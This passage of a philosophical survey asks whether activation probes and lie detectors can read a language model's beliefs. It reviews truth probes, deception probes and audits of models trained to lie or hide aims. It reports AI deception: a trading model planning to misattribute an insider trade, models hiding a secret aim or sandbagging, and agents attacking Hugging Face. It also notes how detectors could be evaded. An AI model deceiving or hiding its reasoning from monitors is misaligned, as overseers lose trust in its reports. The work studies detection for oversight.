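A probe like this needs people who already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without them. They took yes-or-no questions and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two must be true and the other false. So they looked for a probe whose two outputs, *p* for "Yes" and *q* for "No", add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this trivially, so they also required one of the outputs to be close to 0. The training reduces the average over all questions of

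(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a penalty of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13, because the probe has classified both answers as true. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.0025. The formula does not use the correct answers, so the finished probe sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it by whichever labelling was more accurate, so its accuracy could not fall below 50 per cent.

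On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent across five models, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Another test put several wrongly answered questions before each new one to see whether the model would continue the pattern. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8. The activations seemed to retain information about the correct answers that was missing from the model's own answers. But most of the other models answered about as well as before, so the evidence came mainly from UnifiedQA.

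### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to get "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and gave the activations to the labelled probes.

| | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers of the model. The probes did only a little better than guessing even after the extra training, which included the original version of every test statement and negated statements from the other topic.

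The toy probe could fail in the same way. Suppose the first number measures how often a city and a country appear together in text. "Madrid is not in Spain" might then give 4 and 3, and the probe would return 0.82 for a false statement. A probe that ignored "not" would get only about 18 per cent of the negated scientific facts right, because it would be wrong on every fact it had classified correctly without the "not". The real probes did better than that, so they were not simply ignoring the word, but they had not learned to detect truth either.

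The method without labels did no better. On simple statements and their negations, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At two of the three layers, the probe had mostly learned to detect which sentences contained a negation. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for the affirmative sentences and 0.04 for the negated ones. These outputs are confident and add up to about 1, so they satisfy the formula. Burns and colleagues had subtracted each group's average activations to keep the probe from learning to detect negation, but the same step did not work here. Their questions were longer and more structured, however, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better correction probably exists.

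They doubt that it would solve the underlying problem. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can do very well even if it uses only the ground. Similarly, a probe may detect a property that only accompanies truth in the training set, such as being true *and commonly believed*, or true and easy to check online. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are commonly believed and easy to check, so collecting more of them doesn't separate these properties from truth. Requiring logical consistency doesn't either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed add up to 1, just as the probabilities of true and false do.

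Whether a probe tracks a model's beliefs or popular ones matters most when the model and its users disagree. If a model had worked out that a popular belief about medicine was wrong, a probe that tracked popular belief would still label that belief true, and we couldn't use it to learn what the model believed.

The evidence since then has been mixed. Later researchers could detect truthfulness inside models with a linear classifier, the kind in the toy example, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) regards this as compelling evidence for an internal representation of truthfulness. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on altered versions of statements and attributed such representations to "superficial resemblance".

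### From false statements to lies

Even a perfect truth probe would not detect lies, because a model can say something false by mistake. Researchers have become more interested in strategic deception, where a model says something false to achieve an aim. *Truth is Universal* mentions an experiment in which a model used inside information to trade shares in a simulated market. The model then wrote in its private reasoning that it had better attribute the decision to market analysis.

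A model's activations change when it lies on instruction. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested this by telling Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and working out which word each layer would have predicted at each position. The lie was partly formed in the middle layers at the markers between the question and the reply, before the model had produced any of its answer.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from factual statements that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of ordinary replies would count as lies, and reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of the deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at Britain's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual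 words, although the method scores a whole reply by averaging over its words. Correcting this mistake reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on 31 models. They asked each model trivia questions that it had answered correctly when asked neutrally, and added one of 128 instructions, half encouraging lying and half encouraging honesty. The first detector was Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe. For the second, which was new, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read its activations at the "yes" or "no". The third used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on fifty unrelated questions. The fourth was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the written reasoning and the answer.

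They also trained two models to lie without being told to, making 13 versions in all. One version assumes that the user is a woman and tailors its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that each detector classified correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detector | What it reads | Original models, told to lie | Models trained to lie |
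|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe | Activations | 85% | 52% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | Answer probabilities | 85% | 50% |
| Judge | Written reasoning and answer | 95–97% | 82% |

On the accuracy index used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first probe fell from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but a threshold based on ordinary replies was in the wrong place to separate them. The first probe still did no better than chance when Cooney and colleagues merely instructed a model to hide the user's gender. The second scored 85 per cent in that test, so the training seems to have caused its failure.

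The judge had an unfair advantage. To make sure that the models were lying, the researchers kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. A judge that reads the reasoning will naturally do well on models trained this way.

### Showing that a model is lying at all

Cooney and colleagues selected their models so carefully because it is hard to test a lie detector without known lies. A model trained to call the sky green may believe it or may produce the words by reflex, and it is not lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models from earlier research and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Questioning the models can also mislead. An ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, with no hidden aim, answered four of 22 questions as if it had one. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection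 of models' lies and honest replies, an automatic check conflicted with the labels on 34 per cent of the same model's supposed lies and 13 per cent of its supposedly honest replies.

The researchers therefore looked for the hidden belief in other behaviour. They asked the model that assumed the user was a woman to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender, and it chose the feminine. Across new tasks of this sort, the gender models built from one base model behaved as trained in 60 per cent of cases, and those built from the other did so in 78 per cent, although a model could often give a reasonable answer without using the belief.

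Cooney and colleagues, following work by Lewis Smith and others in 2025, point out that this makes the testing circular. To prove that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers need some way to detect the belief, so they can test a detector only on lies that someone can already expose. The same difficulty arose with double agents. A detector that does well on exposed liars may still miss those whose reasoning and conduct don't reveal the lie, and those are the ones we would most want it to catch.

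### Reading a belief and changing it

A probe can find information that a model never uses. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the information they read from the activations also affects the answer. They gave Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions that included a false suggestion, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The correct answer is Paris. Each model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

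To see which city was dominant at a given moment, they copied the activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of a word in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model wrote about Paris, they counted this as a sign that the copied activations encoded Paris. They repeated this at many points, then took the share of signs that favored the true answer and subtracted the share that favored the false one.

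| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the measure does not just detect words in the question. While a model was reasoning, the researchers also added activations that encoded the answer it was not going to choose. This shifted its preference towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They counted any shift in that direction, even if the model still gave its original answer.

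This is better evidence than a probe that only reads activations can provide. But the models were writing about the two cities throughout, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave comparing the activations with the written reasoning to future research. They have shown that the activations influence the answer, but not that examining them reveals more than reading the text does. A sceptic may also doubt that an activation that makes a model talk about Paris amounts to a belief about where Auriol worked.

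Other recent work studies probabilities instead of competing words. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models read sequences produced by random processes with hidden states. A "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Linear probes recovered 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in these probabilities at the best layer, whereas probes trained on shuffled probabilities recovered almost nothing. A probe trained on one process worked on similar processes but poorly on dissimilar ones. Negation had exposed the same weakness in the truth probes.

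*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) first describes a model's choices in a repeated task by the beliefs that would explain them. It then reports that the activations of one model, gpt-oss-20b, changed from round to round as those beliefs would predict. The activations supported an account already drawn from behaviour, much as Smolin and Wilder drew theirs from answers alone. Even an accurate reading of a belief might not predict what a model will do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

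### Searching for a hidden aim

In practice, an auditor may not know what to ask about. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) created this situation by training Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret aim and refuse to admit it. Investigators then had to discover the aim, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that investigators who had the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) and its training data found the aim, while those who could only send it questions and read the replies did not.

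The successful investigators had access to both the model's weights and its training data, so this comparison can't show whether looking inside the model made the difference. Anyone who found a description of the aim in the training data could have guessed the rest without examining any activations. Separating the two advantages would require one group with only the weights and another with only the training data. Training data are also a different kind of evidence from activations. They are part of the history of how a speaker came to use its words, which Davidson wanted the judge to know about, though he did not ask to examine the internal mechanism.

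Researchers have since built more models for such audits. Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained five that hide some of their abilities, and Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) trained models to have 14 different hidden behaviours and to resist confessing them. Cooney and colleagues note that the makers checked only that the models behaved as intended. Taylor's team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). These models can be used to test whether an auditor can find a hidden tendency, but they are poor tests for hidden beliefs.

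An auditor who wants to prevent harm may not need to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several, and the strong hope is that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that responds to misbehaviour in general could fulfil the weak hope by showing an auditor where to look. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and recommends using it alongside other checks because developers can train a model so that the method fails.

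The most important outside audit so far did not use activations. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices and a list of seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved. They learned about the agents' motives from what the agents had written and done.

### Text alone, and text with activations

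Goyal and colleagues measured directly what the activations add by training detectors on the same lies with increasing amounts of access. They instructed four downloadable models either to answer truthfully or to lie about simple factual statements. The first detector received only the question and the reply. The next also received a summary of the probabilities the model had given to its words, and later ones received activations from more and more layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

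Adding the first layer of activations raised the same accuracy index by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The detectors reached 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no activations, 0.92 with one layer of activations and only 100 examples, and 0.98 with one layer and all 3,000 examples. The benefit of activations depended heavily on the model. With text alone, the detectors reached 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral.

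The gain of 0.13 from using activations is measured against a weak baseline. Goyal and colleagues gave the detectors without activations a compressed count of the words in the question and reply, which loses the word order and most of the meaning. The gain therefore doesn't show whether activations improve on a careful reading of the text. The activations may also have contained traces of the instruction to lie, which the researchers had withheld from the detectors. A probe can do well by detecting that instruction rather than lying itself.

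The results on other kinds of lie suggest that something like this happened. With the most data and access, the index averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had learned from but only 0.67 on new kinds. One new kind was wrong answers that models gave to avoid helping with a harmful request. On these, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and adding activations gave slightly worse results than using word probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, by Avi Parrack and colleagues in 2025, detectors that used activations only weakly outperformed those that didn't.

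Cooney and colleagues' results for individual models make a fairer comparison, because their judge could read what the models wrote. On lies that the models told under instruction, the judge matched or beat both probes for all but four models. For Kimi K2.6, for instance, it scored 98 per cent, against 84 for the better probe. The four exceptions were older models, from the Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 and 3 families, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. For these, the judge scored between 52 and 60 per cent, while Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe scored between 74 and 84. The judge presumably could not tell a lie from a mistake when all it had was a false answer.

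So far, probing activations has clearly worked better than reading outputs when a model lies on instruction and writes very little. When the model writes out its reasoning, a good reader of the text has usually done as well as the probes or better. But Cooney and colleagues did not ask the models to hide their lies from the judge, and a model that kept its real reasons out of the text would be much harder to catch by reading. Probes might help with such a model, but they scored only 52 and 65 per cent on models trained to lie, so there is little reason to trust them. At present, someone who wants to know whether a model believes that the bridge is closed will usually learn more by reading its reasoning and asking it for a route than by probing its activations.

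## Can a reading of the mechanism overrule what a speaker says and does?

More accurate probes and scanners may one day let a scientist read a belief in someone's brain that conflicts with everything the person says and does. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a realist view that likens having a belief to having a virus, a comparison he rejects. On that view, the scientist's reading should overrule the person's words and behavior, just as a blood test can reveal an infection in someone who feels perfectly well.

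### A sentence written in the brain

Suppose Nora tells everyone that the bridge is closed. She takes the ferry every morning, warns her neighbours, and has no reason to pretend. A neuroscientist who can decipher "brain writing", sentences that a brain stores in some physical code, finds "The bridge is open" in Nora's brain. *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (Dennett, 1975) sets out conditions that such sentences would have to meet before we could call them a person's beliefs.

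To count as a person's beliefs, the deciphered sentences must fit most of what the person evidently believes and be largely consistent with one another. If too many were obviously false or out of character, they would be a remarkable find but not the person's beliefs. Something in the brain must also read the sentences and use them to guide action. Dennett mentions a signal in the locust's nervous system that accurately encodes the position of its wings. The locust apparently doesn't use this signal, since it flies just as well when experimenters substitute a random one. Likewise, if the sentence in Nora's head affects nothing she says or does, it is not one of her beliefs.

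Dennett also considers a case in which the inserted sentence affects what the person says. A surgeon writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, who has no brother. When a friend in a bar asks whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may catch himself and wonder why he said such a thing. Or he may insist that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland, in which case the surgeon has given him what Dennett calls an "assent-inducing tumor". Dennett thinks Tom has not acquired the belief in either case. Tom is like Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley was assassinated after she had lost every belief that made the sentence meaningful to her.

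Joan Straumanis suggested to Dennett that Tom might instead unconsciously make up other beliefs to support the new one. In a later video for Big Think, Dennett imagines a patient who replies that his brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. This patient is much more like a believer, but the surgeon has then given him a whole set of beliefs rather than one.

Failing to find a stored sentence would not show that a belief was missing either. Dennett believes that New York is not on the moon, that tweed coats are not made of salt, and endlessly many other such things, so his brain cannot store a separate sentence for each belief. It must work most of them out when he needs them, which requires information about which sentences to consult and what follows from them. If that information were also stored as sentences, the brain would need a further mechanism to consult those, and so on without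 end. At least some of what we know must therefore take another form.

Dennett finds brain writing more plausible for *judgements*, the thoughts that occur to us at particular times. But a man may sincerely judge that someone is innocent while believing him guilty. People also remember sentences without believing them. Dennett remembers a character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reading out that Balzac was married in Berditchev. He would repeat the line if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he does not count it among his beliefs. An official who wanted to know whether a man was a true patriot would likewise learn very little from finding the Pledge of Allegiance in his brain.

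### What a representationalist can reply

A representationalist can agree with much of this. On Fodor's view, a representation is a belief only if it plays the right role, so he would not count an idle sentence in Nora's head as a belief. But suppose that whenever she plans a journey, her brain uses the sentences "The bridge is open" and "Nobody must find out that I know" to determine what she says and which way she goes. "The bridge is open" then helps to explain her conduct, even though it contradicts what she says. An interpretationist can accept this too, since Nora would presumably take the bridge if she were sure that nobody would find out.

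A representationalist might also say that Tom did believe for a few seconds that he had a brother. His first answer came from the inserted sentence, and he gave it up when he compared it with everything else he knew, as people do when they notice a mistake. Dennett would answer that a state that cannot survive one obvious question is not what we mean by a belief. Both could describe what happened to Tom in the same way, so they may disagree only about how long a state has to last before we call it a belief.

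Dennett and the representationalist disagree substantively about Sam, an art critic who says that his son, a painter, is a great artist. Sam may believe this, or he may be deceiving himself out of love and know deep down that it is false. If both explanations account equally well for everything Sam does, Dennett doubts that there is any fact about which is correct. A representationalist expects a difference in Sam's brain to settle the question. If that difference would affect what Sam says, does or feels inclined to do in some situation, such as when a friend asks him whether to spend her savings on one of the paintings, Dennett can accept it as evidence. If it would never have such an effect, the representationalist has to explain why it is a difference in what Sam believes and not just in how his brain produces the same belief.

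### The calibration argument

Dennett's cases concern sentences in the brain, but a more general argument applies to any inner measure of belief, including polygraphs, scanners and probes.

1. Before relying on an inner measure, researchers must test it on speakers whose beliefs they already know.
2. They know what those speakers believe from their words and conduct.
3. So the measure has only the authority that it borrows from words and conduct.
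4. So when the measure conflicts with words and conduct, it cannot overrule them.

The first two steps seem right, and Cooney and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they needed known lies to test their lie detectors. But the same reasoning would show that a thermometer can never correct our sense of warmth. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists came to trust thermometers. At first, people had little except their own sensations to judge whether a thermometer worked, and they would have rejected one that showed snow to be warmer than a fire. Yet we now trust thermometers over our hands. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but we still conclude that the water is at one temperature.

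By then thermometers had support that did not come from sensations. They gave steady readings when nothing had changed, different thermometers roughly agreed, and their readings predicted events such as water freezing, which happen whether or not anyone feels cold. The different bowls that the hands were in earlier also explain why the hands disagree. So the third step is wrong as well as the fourth, because even if we first trust an instrument only on the basis of our ordinary judgements, other evidence can later give us more reason to trust it.

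Whether a reading of the mechanism should overrule conduct depends on which is more reliable in the kind of case at hand. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions about what someone believes, conduct gives the right answer in 95 per cent of ordinary cases and a brain scan in 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They conflict whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Conduct is right and the scan wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 per cent of cases, and the scan is right and conduct wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 per cent, so we should usually trust conduct when they conflict. Among skilled pretenders, however, conduct might give the right answer only 60 per cent of the time. If the scan is still right 90 per cent of the time, the two figures become 6 and 36 per cent, and the scan is right in six out of seven conflicts.

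This calculation assumes that the scan is still 90 per cent accurate on pretenders, which no test on ordinary speakers can establish. It also assumes that the scan and the person's conduct mislead us for different reasons, just as a warm bath can mislead the hand without affecting the thermometer. But if researchers train a probe on speakers they have labelled sincere, and some are successful pretenders, the probe may learn to classify pretenders as sincere. The calibration argument is much stronger against such a probe, because the probe has learned the errors it was meant to correct.

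### Measures that researchers tested on people who can report

Doctors first tested the brain scans for imagined tennis on volunteers who could report what they had imagined. Using the scans on a silent patient doesn't overrule his behavior, because once doctors know he may be unable to move, his stillness is hardly evidence that he doesn't understand them. One such man correctly answered questions about his family through the scans, which supported the method independently of the volunteers. But if a patient squeezes a hand whenever a doctor asks and the scanner shows nothing, the doctor should trust the squeeze.

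Trusting a scan that contradicted Nora would be much harder to justify. Suppose researchers find a pattern of brain activity that appears when volunteers read sentences they disbelieve, and then see it when Nora reads "The bridge is closed". The volunteers had no reason to hide anything, so the pattern may mean something different in her. For example, she might be thinking about how much she dislikes the ferry. The polygraph has a similar weakness.

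The researchers would have a better case if they had also tested the scan on people who had hidden a belief until other evidence exposed them. They should be able to explain why Nora's conduct has misled everyone. She might own shares in the ferry company, for example. Most importantly, the scan should let them predict something they couldn't predict from her conduct so far, such as that she will drive over the bridge when she thinks she is alone. If several such predictions came true, it would be unreasonable to keep believing her just because researchers had originally calibrated the scan on people who told the truth.

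### Can anyone read a language model's beliefs from its activations?

Cappelen and Dever argue that interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, cannot by itself reveal a model's mental states. They think finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a model thinks in a certain way.

To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. When he talks, he mostly uses quick shortcuts, such as altering sentences he remembers, and the module only checks and corrects these shortcuts in idle moments. He is still following the rules, though someone who examined his brain while he spoke would find only the shortcuts. A linguist who corrected him could even do the module's job from outside his head. Likewise, a model given "If A, then B", "If B,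 then C" and "If C, then D" may reason to "If A, then D" even if no probe can find the steps. A representationalist like Fodor can agree about the rules but will still insist that the model must represent A, B, C and D to reason about them.

Cappelen and Dever argue against sufficiency with the example of a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one part of the network, think it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that this part detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the researchers supplied the label, and that something further must make the network's state *about* snouts. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

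This is a good objection to inferring what part of a network represents from a picture, but researchers can also run experiments on the network. If they disabled the supposed snout detector and the network could no longer recognise dogs that faced the camera, but still recognised them from behind, they would have a much better reason to call it a snout detector. Cappelen and Dever accept that findings about a network might support conclusions about what it represents when combined with further philosophical argument, and deny only that the findings are enough on their own.

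Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic, though he agrees that the findings need a theory. He proposes that researchers aim to explain AI systems by their *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, because a system that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that wants them to.

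Chalmers's eventual aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes the bridge is closed arguably also believes endless further things, such as that the bridge is closed or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests that the log might include only active judgements. That would avoid Dennett's problem about storing endless beliefs, but Dennett's warning about Sam would then apply, because a system's judgement may not match the belief that guides the rest of its conduct.

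To write the log, researchers would need the system's computational states, some facts about its surroundings, and a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers call such a theory *psychosemantics*, after the title of Fodor's book. Most versions appeal to information, use, or both. A state carries *information* about the bridge if it reliably varies with whether the bridge is closed. Its *use* is what it leads the system to do, such as recommending the ferry. Information seems to explain perception well but abstract ideas such as democracy badly. Use often leaves several interpretations open, so many philosophers now combine the two. Nobody has a complete theory, and Chalmers doesn't claim that one is certain to be possible.

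Chalmers needs a less demanding theory than Fodor's, because he does not require a system to have sentence-like representations. He also allows for attitudes in a broader sense, which do not require a mind, so a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. His project is closer to Lewis's than to Davidson's, because an interpreter limited to behaviour would have to ignore most of what goes into the log.

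Some research tests both what information a network's activations carry and how the network uses it. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, a network learned to play Othello, and researchers used probes to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activations for a black tile to those for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

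Other researchers have done to a language model almost exactly what Dennett's surgeon did to Tom. They adjusted a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change had some of the effects one would expect of a belief. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The model had acquired more than Tom's isolated sentence, but less than a person would have if she thought the tower was in Rome.

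### Four tests for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose researchers want to find out whether a model believes that the bridge is closed. They compute a score from the model's activations, for example with a probe, and think that a high score for a statement means the model takes that statement to be true.

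| Criterion | What it requires | Test in the case of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The score is mostly right about things the model ought to know | If the model has read a reliable notice that the bridge is closed, "The bridge is closed" scores high |
| Coherence | Scores for related statements fit together | "The bridge is not closed" then scores low, and "The bridge is shut" scores high |
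| Uniformity | The same way of computing the score works for different subjects | The formula that works for bridges also works for chemistry and history |
| Use | The model relies on the state in deciding what to say | If researchers alter the activations to lower the score, the model starts sending drivers across the bridge |

Researchers can test accuracy only on questions whose answers they are sure of, which excludes most of the disputed questions they want a model's opinion on. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Neither test is enough alone, since the probes that failed on sentences containing "not" had been trained for accuracy or for coherence.

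Uniformity would let researchers extend the score to questions they cannot answer themselves. Dennett illustrates why this matters with nine light bulbs in a row, which can be on or off in 512 different patterns, enough to represent every number from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow the binary system, someone who learns the system can work out numbers he has not yet seen. If the patterns were assigned at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but learning 500 patterns would not help with the other 12. A model might likewise track truth so haphazardly that a probe tested on statements about cities would be no use for statements about bridges. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence of this problem, in which the activations that marked truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They accept that such a model could still have beliefs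 in some sense, and require uniformity mainly because researchers could not otherwise read them.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model which of two similar record players, one priced at $50 and the other at $75, to buy to save money. Researchers alter the model's activations so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false. If it then recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", that is evidence that it was relying on the altered state. Most beliefs are harder to test, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs about the bridge but would tell the driver different things.

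Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. For example, a model cannot spend its winnings, so offering it a bet may show nothing about its beliefs. This reason is weaker now, because Smolin and Wilder have predicted strong models' decisions quite well from a single number, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued some of their plans for days.

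Their criteria also suggest how a reading of a model could avoid the calibration argument. Accuracy depends on answers that people already have, but the other three criteria can support the score without those answers. If a score met all four criteria and showed that the model took the bridge to be open while telling a driver it was closed, researchers could reasonably trust the score over the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that such a method could eventually find a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones.

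But a state passes the test of use only if changing it changes what the model says or does. So researchers who trust the score over the statement are relying partly on the model's other behavior, such as the route it would recommend to someone it had no reason to mislead. If a reading conflicted with everything the model would say or do in any circumstances, the state behind it would fail the test, and researchers would have no more reason to call it a belief than they have for the idle sentence in Nora's head.
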